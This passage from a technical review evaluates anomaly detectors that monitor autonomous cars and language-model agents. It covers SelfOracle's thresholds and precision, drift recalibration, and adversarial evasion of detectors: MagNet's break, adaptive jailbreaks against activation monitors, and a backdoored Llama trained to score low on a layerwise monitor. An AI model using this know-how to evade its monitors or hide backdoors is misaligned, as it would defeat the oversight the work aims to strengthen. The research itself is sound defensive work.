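| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 121 of 526 | 4.6%, 11.9% | 232 of 526 | 0.2%, 5.2% |
| Single-layer autoencoder | 0.907 | 145 of 526 | 5.2%, 10.6% | 212 of 526 | 0.2%, 5.3% |
| Five-layer autoencoder | 0.911 | 232 of 526 | 4.5%, 6.1% | 468 of 526 | 0.9%, 1.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 507 of 526 | 2.2%, 0.5% | 526 of 526 | 0%, 0% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 463 of 513 | 0%, 0.7% | 495 of 513 | 0%, 0.2% |

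The LSTM's AUROC was nearly equal to the variational autoencoder's, but at the 5% setting the LSTM missed 90% of the failures, while the autoencoder missed 23%. The LSTM missed so many mostly because its threshold was far too high. The threshold was set using a fitted distribution and should have produced false alarms on 5% of familiar stretches, but the actual rate rounded to zero. Given the LSTM's AUROC, a lower threshold would probably have caught many more failures.

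Developers could have found this problem without labelled failures by running the detector on new normal laps and comparing the false-alarm rate with the target. If the rate is well below the target, they can lower the threshold. This check is worth doing with any fitted distribution.

The false-alarm rates also depend on how repeated alarms are counted. Stocco and colleagues assumed that the driver or a safety system takes over at the first alarm, so they did not count further false alarms that came directly after it. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at the 1% setting, so its total of 16,242 normal stretches in unfamiliar conditions should be complete. The variational autoencoder's total at the 5% setting is 8,649, and the missing 7,593 were apparently repeated false alarms. If so, the alarm was on during about 53% of the safe driving in unfamiliar conditions, compared with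 the published rate of 11.9%.

The introduction to the 2019 preprint overstates SelfOracle's performance. It claims that SelfOracle anticipated 77% of failures with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal driving, but in the results the 77% comes from the 5% setting, where the false-alarm rate in familiar weather was 4.6%. At the 1% setting, the same autoencoder anticipated 56% of failures. The version published in 2020 keeps the 77% figure but drops the sentence about 1% false alarms.

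Both versions say that SelfOracle can give up to six seconds' warning. The researchers were surprised that performance fell only slightly as they asked for earlier warnings. They attribute this to the test tracks, which always contained a fairly high level of unusual weather, so the detector may have been responding to the weather in general rather than to signs of a particular crash.

### Later driving monitors

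An input detector gets little evidence of a problem when the fault is in the driving network itself. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested SelfOracle on 265 failures, some caused by deliberately faulty driving networks in ordinary sunshine. They compared it with two measures of the driving network's uncertainty.

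Deep ensembles train several copies of the driving network from different random starting weights and measure how much their steering angles differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off different units at random each time, and measures the spread in the same way. The table gives recall, then precision, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Faulty networks | All |
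|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95%, 72% | 84%, 44% | 57%, 65% | 79%, 60% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96%, 22% | 83%, 26% | 95%, 63% | 92%, 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100%, 42% | 89%, 91% | 92%, 100% | 94%, 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 90%, 91% | 93%, 98% | 94%, 96% |

SelfOracle did well in extreme conditions, but it caught only 57% of the failures of faulty networks, and 41% when the warning had to come three seconds ahead. The camera images in the faulty networks' runs looked normal, so an autoencoder would be expected to reconstruct them well. An ensemble of five models did much better and took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle.

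Some of these figures are probably optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues tried five gamma thresholds for each method on the same failures and reported the best result. They also describe the false alarms in two different ways, as coming from normal runs and from abnormal ones, which makes the precision figures harder to interpret than the recall. Even so, the gap on faulty networks is too large for the choice of threshold to explain. Ensembles are hard to use elsewhere mainly because someone has to train several copies of the watched model, which is expensive for a large language model and impossible for most of its customers.

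Another way to test the driving network is to alter its input slightly. Ayerdi and colleagues mirrored, blurred or darkened each camera image and checked whether the steering angle changed as it should. A mirrored road, for example, should produce the opposite angle. On a small physical vehicle, the best versions detected up to 65% of anomalies in the surroundings and all of those caused by faulty networks. In simulation, the figures were 54% and 88%. They report that the method matched or outperformed SelfOracle, ensembles and dropout.

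But access to a network's internals does not always help. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Nikhil Advani (2026; not the Advani who developed *Trajectory Guard*) studied a network that plans a car's path. A monitor trained on labelled failures using the network's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For a network that draws road maps, the figures were 0.780 with internal activations and 0.825 with outputs alone. SelfOracle's weakness on faulty networks may therefore come as much from ignoring the network's outputs as from lacking its activations.

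By contrast, *EvoEye* (2026) reads internal signals from several parts of the driving system. It then searches in simulation for situations that its monitor predicts wrongly and uses them to improve the monitor. This loses the advantage of training on normal data alone, but simulated crashes are much easier to collect than real ones.

### From a false-alarm rate to precision

Precision depends on how rare failures are, and a short formula gives the exact relationship. Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Among N records, pN are failures, of which rpN raise an alarm. The other (1 − p)N are normal, and f(1 − p)N of them raise one. N cancels out of the ratio of true alarms to all alarms, which leaves:

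precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 20 of 1,000 stretches of driving lead to a failure, SelfOracle, with a recall of 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of 0.046 in familiar weather, would raise about 15 true alarms (0.77 × 20) and 45 false ones (0.046 × 980). Its precision would be about 25%, close to the 24% of the GRU for agent traces at the same prevalence.

The table repeats the calculation for the variational autoencoder's other results. Every row uses recall from unfamiliar conditions, because the driving networks did not crash in familiar weather.

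| Setting | Source of false-alarm rate | True alarms | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Familiar weather | 15 | 5 | 45 | 25% |
| 5% | Unfamiliar conditions | 15 | 5 | 117 | 12% |
| 1% | Familiar weather | 11 | 9 | 2 | 85% |
| 1% | Unfamiliar conditions | 11 | 9 | 51 | 18% |

The stricter setting raises only two false alarms in familiar weather, but it misses nearly half the failures. In unfamiliar conditions, most of its alarms are false. A developer who measured false alarms only on familiar data would expect a precision of 85% but might get 18%.

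Rearranging the formula gives the false-alarm rate needed for a chosen precision. For half of all alarms to be real, f must equal rp/(1 − p). With a recall of 0.77, that is 1.6% if 2% of records are failures, but only 0.08% if 0.1% are. Checking that a detector meets the second target requires thousands of normal records.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so Stocco and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.924 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.32.

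Many companies could start from the number of alarms their staff can check. If a service handles 10,000 sessions a day and analysts can review 50 false alarms, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.5%. Developers can then set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of normal scores and measure recall. If recall is too low, the detector needs better inputs or a second check that takes less staff time, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

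A second threshold can help when normal and abnormal scores overlap. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* proposes that the detector give no verdict on scores between a lower and an upper limit. A company monitoring an AI agent could have a language model review sessions that score between the limits, and act immediately only on those above the upper limit.

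### Smoothing scores over time

A single odd camera image seldom makes a car crash, but it can cause a false alarm. SelfOracle therefore raises an alarm only when the average error of the last k images passes the threshold. Suppose that k is 5, the threshold is 0.056 and the error is normally 0.038. If glare raises the error to 0.09 for one image, the average reaches only 0.048 and there is no alarm. If heavy rain raises the error to 0.07 for every image, the average passes the threshold at the third image, about a quarter of a second after the rain begins. Stocco and colleagues found that varying k between 4 and 15 images (half a stretch) made little difference.

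Developers should set the threshold using smoothed scores, because averages vary less than single scores. In the gamma example, averaging five independent errors would lower the threshold for 1% false alarms from 0.065 to 0.049. Consecutive real images resemble each other, so the threshold would fall less. Stocco and colleagues fitted the distribution to single errors but then compared the threshold with averages, which may be one reason their false-alarm rates in familiar weather were sometimes far below the target. Grewal and colleagues avoided this mismatch by fitting the distribution to the highest score in each stretch.

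Smoothing works well for problems that last, such as bad weather or an agent stuck in a loop. But averaging can hide a single harmful step, so agents that can move money or delete files also need a threshold for individual steps.

### Recalibrating after drift

A threshold is valid only for the kind of normal data developers used to set it. The jailbreak detector, for example, raised false alarms on harder picture questions. Normal behaviour in a live service also drifts over time.

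The easiest response is to recalibrate, which means keeping the network and setting a new threshold from recent normal scores. This works when normal scores have all risen a little but are still lower than those of most failures. If normal scores now overlap with those of failures, raising the threshold to remove false alarms also causes the detector to miss more failures, so developers need to retrain the network.

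A change in the number of alarms is an early sign of drift. A service with 10,000 normal sessions a day and a false-alarm rate of 1% should have about 100 false alarms a day, and random variation would seldom take the number outside 80 to 120. If it suddenly rises to 200, either normal behaviour has changed or somebody is attacking the service. Automatically raising the threshold until the number returned to 100 would also silence alarms during an attack, so someone should first read a sample of the flagged sessions and use only confirmed normal ones to set the new threshold.

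A sample of unflagged sessions is also useful, because drift can lower scores as well as raise them. If a new version of an agent takes fewer steps and writes shorter replies, its errors on normal sessions may fall. An attack could then score higher than normal sessions but stay below the old threshold. There would also be fewer alarms, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

*Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) describes a framework that keeps retraining a car's failure predictor on what it encounters on the road, to reduce false alarms. Retraining a detector this way would expose it to gradual poisoning if the agent it monitors reads messages from strangers.

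## Testing the detector with inputs altered to fool it

Most of the detection rates so far come from records that nobody had altered to get past the detector. A robustness test measures how those rates change when somebody alters the records. The results depend heavily on the rules of the test, so developers should settle the rules before running any attacks.

### The rules of the test

A test must specify what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and by how much, and whether the attack must still work after the input is altered. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of knowledge. An oblivious attacker knows the watched model but doesn't know about the detector. A grey-box attacker knows how the detector works but not its weights, and a white-box attacker knows everything, including the threshold.

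The two-feature autoencoder shows why the other rules matter. Its squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, where x₁ is the rescaled number of tool calls and x₂ is the rescaled running time. Suppose it raises an alarm when the error is above 1. The record (2, −1) has an error of 4.5, so it raises an alarm. If the attacker can only make the session last longer, the record passes once the error has fallen to 1:

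(2 − x₂)²/2 = 1, so x₂ = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

An attacker who can change only the running time has to raise it by about 1.59 standard deviations. An attacker who can also reduce the number of tool calls needs only smaller changes. Lowering the number of tool calls and raising the running time by 0.79 standard deviations each gives (1.21, −0.21), which also has an error of 1. If the test allows a change of at most 1 standard deviation in each figure, the detector withstands the first attacker but fails against the second.

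Adding a delay probably wouldn't interfere with a theft, but making fewer tool calls might leave it unfinished. A test based only on the anomaly score would count both as successful evasions.

Tests on images usually limit the size of the pixel changes so that a person would notice little difference. Text has no equally natural measure of change, so a test for agents might instead limit which fields the attacker can write to and how long each entry can be.

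The threshold also has to stay fixed during the test, since a detector that flags everything would catch every attack. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts, then tested it on 500 attacks and 500 other harmless prompts. They separately measured false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. SelfDefend flagged 4% of ordinary prompts but 55% of the dangerous-sounding ones, so its high recall is weaker evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

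Zhang and colleagues also require the jailbreak to work. Their main measure multiplies the share of attacks that get a harmful answer by the share that raise no alarm. If 72% of attacks work and the detector misses 24%, the result is 17%. This assumes that whether an attack works is unrelated to whether it is detected. If every missed attack worked, the true figure would be 24%, and if none did, it would be zero. Counting the attacks that both work and escape detection would avoid the problem.

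### MagNet and its failure

*MagNet* (2017), an early and influential attempt to catch altered images with autoencoders, shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It defends image classifiers using autoencoders trained only on normal images. The paper argues that a defence should not depend on how any particular attack works, which is also the main argument for training a detector on normal data.

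*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes MagNet's two stages. The first rejects an image if its reconstruction error is too high, or if the classifier's output for the image differs too much from its output for the rebuilt copy. This comparison of outputs resembles the score that Vacanti and Van Looveren later used. If the image passes, the second stage gives the classifier the rebuilt copy instead of the original, because rebuilding should remove alterations too small to detect.

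MagNet did well against oblivious attackers. Its developers claimed it would also withstand grey-box attackers, partly because it trained several autoencoders and picked one at random to rebuild the images.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) refuted the grey-box claim about six months later in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained their own copies of the defence and altered images to fool those copies. The images nearly always fooled the original defence too, although Carlini and Wagner had no access to its weights. The table gives the success rate and the average size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

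| Images | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Size of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| Handwritten digits | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| Small colour photographs | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| Small colour photographs | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on digits and 50% larger on photographs, but the altered photographs still differed very little from the originals. The test was hard for the attacker, because each image had to get past the detector and make the classifier choose a particular wrong label.

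Rebuilding an image can even make the alteration worse. Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence that uses a different kind of network to clean images. Their attack altered images so that the cleaning network's output fooled the classifier. On average, the attacked images were a distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away.

*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective even against oblivious attackers when they kept the sum of the absolute pixel changes small, rather than the sum of their squares. Such attacks tend to make larger changes to fewer pixels.

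Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a defence with a white-box attack before claiming it is robust. For a grey-box claim, they recommend attacking a copy of the defence, because attacks made for an undefended model make the defence look stronger than it is. Vacanti and Van Looveren's detector likewise did worse once the attacker knew about the autoencoder.

### The claim that autoencoders are inherently robust

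Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*. They found that an image classifier labelled more of the attacked images correctly when they placed an ordinary autoencoder in front of it. They called this an inherent property of autoencoders.

The main concern was to rule out gradient masking, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel. A defence that flattens or scrambles the gradient stops those attacks without making the model any harder to fool by other means. The tests therefore also included attacks prepared on a separately trained copy, which don't need the real system's gradient.

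The table gives the percentage of images the classifier labelled correctly. The largest change per pixel is on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images and attack | Prepared on | Largest change | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one step | Real system | 20 | 69.9 | 89.0 |
| Digits, many steps | Real system | 20 | 30.6 | 71.2 |
| Digits, many steps | Real system | 80 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
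| Digits, many steps | Copy | 80 | 1.1 | 71.9 |
| Photographs, one step | Real system | 5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Photographs, many steps | Real system | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Photographs, many steps | Copy | 10 | 18.3 | 44.9 |

The autoencoder helped a good deal against weak attacks and attacks prepared on a copy. It made almost no difference against the strongest white-box attacks, so the term "inherent robustness" overstates the result. For example, Carlini and Wagner's standard attack left the classifier with 9.4% accuracy on digits, compared with 8.5% without the autoencoder.

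The results on copies still seem to conflict with MagNet's failure, since 71.9% of the digits survived here, compared with only 1% for MagNet. The size of the changes doesn't explain the difference, because changing every pixel of a digit by 80 levels amounts to about 8.8 on Carlini and Wagner's scale, far more than the 2.25 they needed. The difference is more likely due to the quality of the attacks. Kim and colleagues used standard attacks on one copy at a time, while Carlini and Wagner designed theirs for MagNet and tuned it against many copies together.

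Kim and colleagues suggest that the benefit arises because an autoencoder doesn't need to identify the digit in an image, so it may ignore the details that attackers exploit to change the label. To support this, they trained a network to classify digits and rebuild them at the same time. Giving more weight to rebuilding raised accuracy from 28.8% to 39.9% under a moderate attack, but only from 0.02% to 0.51% under a stronger one. They acknowledge that smaller gradients may have contributed to the white-box results on digits.

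These experiments show that an autoencoder can weaken some attacks on a classifier that receives its output. They don't show that it can detect those attacks, because none of them measured an anomaly score or an alarm. MagNet is the more relevant precedent for detection.

### Stress tests on language models

Three teams that developed anomaly detectors for language models in 2026 also attacked their own detectors: Zhang and colleagues; Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*; and Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detectors all read activations, but the teams assumed very different attackers.

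| | Chen and colleagues | Min and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Distance from clusters of safe activations | Distance from normal layer-to-layer changes | Isolation forest on the ranks of similar prompts |
| Attacker controls | The prompt | The watched model's training | The prompt |
| Attack tuned to defeat | The model's refusals | The detector | Both |

The detector in the first test failed completely. Chen and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to expand activations into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are above zero for any one input. They group the lists for safe data into clusters. The anomaly score is the distance from a new list to the centre of the nearest cluster, and does not use the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

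They then tried to jailbreak Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 1.5B with 50 harmful requests each. The attack worked on 49 requests with Llama 3 and 47 with Qwen2. The detector flagged none of the 50 requests on either model, so its true recall against this attack is probably below about 6% on each. On ordinary unsafe data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.937 with Llama 3, although its recall was only 46% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

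In what Chen and colleagues call an adaptive attack, the attacker adapted only to the model's refusals and never tried to lower the anomaly score. They say the detector failed because an attacker can move inputs below a fixed threshold even if the detector generally ranks unsafe inputs well. Attackers can do this, but the explanation better fits one who targets the detector than this one, who evaded it by accident. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the detector is robust, and they point out that an attacker who knew about it would do at least as well.

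The second test gave the attacker much more power. Min and colleagues consider a company that downloads a language model with a backdoor. Their detector measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next. It compares those changes with the changes for 200 clean examples using a Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations and accounts for values that normally vary together.

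The attacker in this test knows the whole detector and trains the model to give triggered inputs low anomaly scores. A penalty weight sets how strongly the training favours low scores. Min and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B with three triggers: a single inserted token (BadNet), a longer prefix (Sleeper) and a prefix that reads like an instruction (VPI). The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs missed by the full detector, then by a version that uses only one layer.

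| Penalty weight | BadNet | Sleeper | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 27.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 15.5, 97.0 | 2.0, 98.5 | 0, 35.0 |
| 5 | 16.5, 90.0 | 4.0, 97.0 | 76.5, 100 |

Reading every layer helped. For two of the triggers, the full detector still stopped at least 83% of inputs at the highest penalty, while the single-layer version stopped 10% or fewer. But an attacker can choose both the trigger and the penalty, so the full detector's worst result in the table, 76.5%, matters most. The detector also had a fairly low threshold. Before the attacker adapted, it raised false alarms on 13–18% of clean inputs for these three backdoors.

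Min and colleagues think the results for BadNet and Sleeper levelled off because a stronger penalty would stop the backdoor from working. Haselhorst and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to hide their Harry Potter backdoor. Min and colleagues don't report how often the adapted backdoors worked with the detector switched off, which would directly test their explanation. They also leave adaptive jailbreaks and planted instructions for future work.

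These two tests don't show that the layer-by-layer detector is more robust, because neither team tested the other's attack. An attacker who controls training can reshape the model's activations but has to keep the backdoor working. An attacker who controls only the prompt can't change the model but can try as many wordings as the service allows.

### A detector that held up better

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the usual threat to a live service, because their white-box attacker controls the prompt and targets both the model and the detector. They tested their own detector, MTK, and four others. MTK compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all the references by how similar their activations are to the new prompt's and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. An isolation forest trained on harmless prompts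 then scores the list of ranks.

The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. The ordinary attacks belong to the same family as the adaptive ones but do not target the detector.

| Detector | What it uses | Recall, ordinary attacks | Recall, adaptive attacks | Adaptive attacks that worked and escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to activations typical of refusals | 83% | 4% | 78% |
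| SaP | A learned safe region in one layer | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | A classifier on the last layer | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | Ranks across all layers | 95% | 76% | 17% |

The last column is approximate because it uses the multiplied estimate. On a second model, Vicuna 7B, recall fell to zero for the other four detectors, while MTK caught 85% of the attacks. MTK's false-alarm rate was 4–5% in both cases.

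This is the most encouraging of the three tests, but it may overstate MTK's robustness for two reasons. First, ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't follow their gradient. The attack had to target a smoother substitute, such as the distance to harmless prompts. That makes MTK harder to attack, but it may also be gradient masking, and a better substitute could lower its recall. Second, Zhang and colleagues took each detector's results from the attack setting that produced the most successful jailbreaks. A setting with fewer jailbreaks but more evasion might have got more attacks past the detectors.

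MTK and the layer-by-layer detector both use signals from every layer, and both did better than detectors that use only one layer. This suggests that it helps to make an attacker satisfy many checks at once. Similarly, in the water-plant experiments, two detectors running side by side were much harder to poison than either alone.

### The missing tests

None of the detectors attacked in these three tests was a recurrent network or an autoencoder that scores by reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues built a version that uses reconstruction error, and its recall on ordinary unsafe data was similar (45% with Llama 3), but they ran the jailbreak test only on the version that measures distance. Liang and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on their jailbreak autoencoder. The closest evidence for recurrent networks is the GRU that lost all its recall when Abbasi and colleagues padded a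 field that attackers can write to.

The evidence against relying on an autoencoder here is indirect. It comes from tests on images, where MagNet failed, and from tests of other kinds of language-model detectors, most of which also failed. An attacker who finds one of the blind spots that Bouman and Heskes described may also be able to make a large change and still get a low score.

Agents' traces differ from images in ways that could help the defender. An outsider who plants text in a web page can't directly set the numbers that the detector reads, because the text has to persuade the agent to take the actions that produce the trace. Steps are also discrete, so the attacker can't change a tool call by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel. Altering stored traces can't show whether these obstacles are enough, because the altered text might no longer persuade the agent.

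A proper test would run the agent live. For an agent that reads e-mail, the attacker could write the messages but not edit the log, and the mail system would limit the messages' length. The developers would use normal sessions to set the detector's threshold beforehand, and would count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the planted instruction and the detector raises no alarm during that session. They would run the same attacks with the detector switched off, to separate those it stopped from those that would have failed anyway. They should also test attackers who know different amounts about the detector, since a stranger sending e-mail is unlikely to have its weights but may well be able to build a copy.

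## Hardening the detector by adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, is among the most effective known defences for image classifiers. It is harder to apply to anomaly detectors because their training data contain no attacks to alter. Nearly all the evidence comes from images, and the rest from industrial sensors.

### The training loop

For an autoencoder, one round of training has five steps:

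1. Take a normal record and add a small random change.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each number would increase the reconstruction error, and move each number one small step in that direction.
3. If any number is now further from its original value than a preset limit, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually about ten times.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the altered record.

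The search in steps 1 to 4 is a standard attack known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. As a formula, the whole procedure looks for the weights θ that achieve:

min over θ of the average over normal records of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖² ]

Here AE is the autoencoder with weights θ, δ is the change to the record, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number, which must not exceed the limit ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the training.

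The two-feature autoencoder from earlier sections has an error of (x₁ − x₂)²/2. In this example, the search starts from the normal record (2, 2), moves in steps of 0.2 and can change each figure by at most 0.5. The error is flat at (2, 2), so the search has no direction to follow until the random change moves it, say to (2.1, 2). It then goes to (2.3, 1.8), (2.5, 1.6) and finally (2.5, 1.5), where both figures are at the limit and the error is 0.5. Training would next try to reduce that error.

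Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten search steps plus the weight update take roughly eleven times as much as normal training. That would be impractical for a large language model, but most detectors are small. The LumiMAS autoencoders took under five minutes to retrain on a graphics card, and adversarial training would raise that to just under an hour. On an ordinary processor, the retraining time would rise from 68 minutes to about twelve and a half hours.

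### Why altered normal records are not enough

Altering a normal record can cause a false alarm, while altering an anomaly can cause a miss. The training loop above uses only normal records, so it trains the network to avoid false alarms. It can also make misses more likely, because the network learns to rebuild a wider range of odd records.

Suppose the two-feature autoencoder has a code of two numbers, which lets it reproduce a share k of the gap between the features. Its error is then (1 − k)²(x₁ − x₂)²/2. Training on altered normal records increases k, which lowers the error on anomalies as well as on those records. At k = 0.5, the error on the altered record (2.5, 1.5) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, and the error on the anomaly (2, −1) has fallen by the same factor, from 4.5 to about 1.1. At k = 1, the error is zero for every input, so the network can't detect any anomalies.

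Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, measured both effects on images. They trained an autoencoder on one kind of image, such as the digit 8, used the other nine kinds as anomalies, and averaged the results after doing this for all ten kinds. The table gives the AUROC when the attack alters different parts of the test set.

| Images | Records altered | Ordinary autoencoder | After adversarial training |
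|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 0.964 | 0.961 |
| Digits | Normal only | 0.167 | 0.745 |
| Digits | Anomalies only | 0.939 | 0.753 |
| Digits | Both | 0.051 | 0.357 |
| Clothing | None | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Clothing | Normal only | 0.284 | 0.656 |
| Clothing | Anomalies only | 0.788 | 0.677 |
| Clothing | Both | 0.088 | 0.368 |

Adversarial training greatly improved detection when the attack altered normal images, but made it worse when the attack altered only anomalies. Lo and colleagues attribute the worse result to the network overfitting to altered normal images.

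They use the attack on both normal and anomalous data as their standard test because it is the strongest. This is a fair way to compare defences, but it doesn't match the main threat to a live AI service. Someone who wants to hide a hijacked session can usually alter only that session, so the relevant rows are "anomalies only". The ordinary autoencoder did better in those rows. The "normal only" rows matter if someone wants to swamp analysts with false alarms, for example by sending many harmless but carefully altered requests.

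Adversarial training also gave less protection against an attacker without the detector's weights. When Lo and colleagues tested the autoencoder on digits altered using a different network, the AUROC was 0.790 for the ordinary version and 0.691 for the adversarially trained one. The difference was small on the other four image collections.

### Three defences built for autoencoders

ARAE, which Salehi and colleagues developed, stabilises the code in the bottleneck rather than the output. It searches for the change that moves the code furthest and adds a penalty for that movement to the usual training loss:

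loss = reconstruction error + γ · max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

Here g is the encoder and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The main aim is to detect ordinary anomalies better. An encoder that ignores tiny changes should have to rely on more meaningful features, such as the shape of a digit, so the autoencoder should rebuild unfamiliar images less well.

A stable code doesn't guarantee a stable anomaly score. In the two-feature example, where the code is the average of the two figures, raising both by 0.5 moves the code as far as possible but leaves the error at zero. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes the error most and leaves the code unchanged. Lo and colleagues found a similar mismatch on digits. Changes aimed at the code lowered an ordinary autoencoder's AUROC from 0.964 to 0.773, but changes aimed at the score lowered it to 0.051. ARAE trains against changes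 aimed at the code, which are therefore a fairly weak attack.

Lo and colleagues also say that its original robustness test was too easy. The test altered only normal images, and the attack tried to increase the difference between the rebuilt image and the clean original. A detector in use never receives the clean original, so a serious attack has to target the difference between the rebuilt image and the altered one.

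In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) used sensor data from water testbeds, where the anomalies were real physical attacks. They altered the readings during those attacks to lower the reconstruction error. They considered adversarial training unsuitable because the training data contain no labelled anomalies. Their method, APAE, instead changes how the autoencoder reconstructs a record.

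Suppose the detector could always find the closest record that its decoder can produce, and used the distance to that record as its score. By the triangle inequality, an attacker who moves a record by a distance ε could then change the score by at most ε. The two-feature autoencoder already works this way, because its rebuilt copy is the nearest point on the diagonal. The anomaly (2, −1) is about 2.12 from the diagonal, and a threshold of 1 on the squared error is also a distance of 1. The attacker therefore has to move the record by at least 1.12, which is how far it moved in the earlier example when both figures changed by 0.79.

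Real decoders are too complicated for the closest record to be found exactly, so APAE approximates it by adjusting the code step by step until the rebuilt copy fits as well as possible. It also divides each sensor's error by a typical error for that sensor, so the sensors hardest to rebuild don't dominate the score. The geometric limit doesn't strictly hold for an approximate search, and it offers no protection in the blind spots that Bouman and Heskes found, because an anomaly that the decoder can reproduce already has a distance of zero.

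Lo and colleagues' method, PrincipaLS, combines adversarial training with a much narrower code. Their encoder turns an image into a 4 × 4 grid with hundreds of numbers in each cell. PrincipaLS replaces the numbers in each cell with a multiple of one fixed pattern, then represents the resulting 16 multipliers as a mixture of eight fixed maps. It learns the pattern and maps from normal images during training and doesn't change them in use, so an attacker can influence only eight numbers. The decoder tends to produce something like the normal digit whatever the input, so other digits get a large reconstruction error.

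Lo and colleagues tested all these methods with the same basic network. Each pair of figures gives the AUROC without an attack, then the AUROC under an attack that alters both normal images and anomalies. The number in brackets is the largest change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | ARAE | APAE | PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (25) | 0.964, 0.051 | 0.961, 0.357 | 0.965, 0.133 | 0.925, 0.104 | 0.973, 0.706 |
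| Clothing (16) | 0.892, 0.088 | 0.890, 0.368 | 0.901, 0.262 | 0.861, 0.174 | 0.909, 0.613 |
| Small photographs (8) | 0.550, 0.034 | 0.546, 0.145 | 0.578, 0.087 | 0.552, 0.097 | 0.577, 0.246 |
| Industrial products (2) | 0.667, 0.032 | 0.655, 0.053 | not tested | 0.621, 0.058 | 0.638, 0.243 |
| Surveillance video (8) | 0.523, 0.034 | 0.527, 0.168 | not tested | 0.510, 0.048 | 0.498, 0.223 |

PrincipaLS had the best score under attack on every collection, and it slowed the detector by only 13%, compared with 78% for APAE. Lo and colleagues also wrote two attacks aimed at its narrow code, and neither worked better than the standard attack. But on the last three collections, PrincipaLS's AUROC under attack was below 0.25, which is worse than guessing. The autoencoders were poor detectors of those images even without an attack, so there was little performance to protect.

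The figures for APAE don't refute Goodge and colleagues, who altered only anomalies. PrincipaLS looks less impressive when only anomalies are altered. Its AUROC was lower than the ordinary autoencoder's on digits (0.881 against 0.939) and clothing (0.781 against 0.788), and higher only on small photographs (0.407 against 0.332). These results are a weak case for hardening an autoencoder with normal data alone if the main worry is hidden attacks.

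### Adding artificial anomalies

One way to harden a detector is to make artificial anomalies, alter them to look normal, and train the detector to keep giving them high anomaly scores. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) argue in *RODEO* that these anomalies have to be varied and fairly similar to the normal data.

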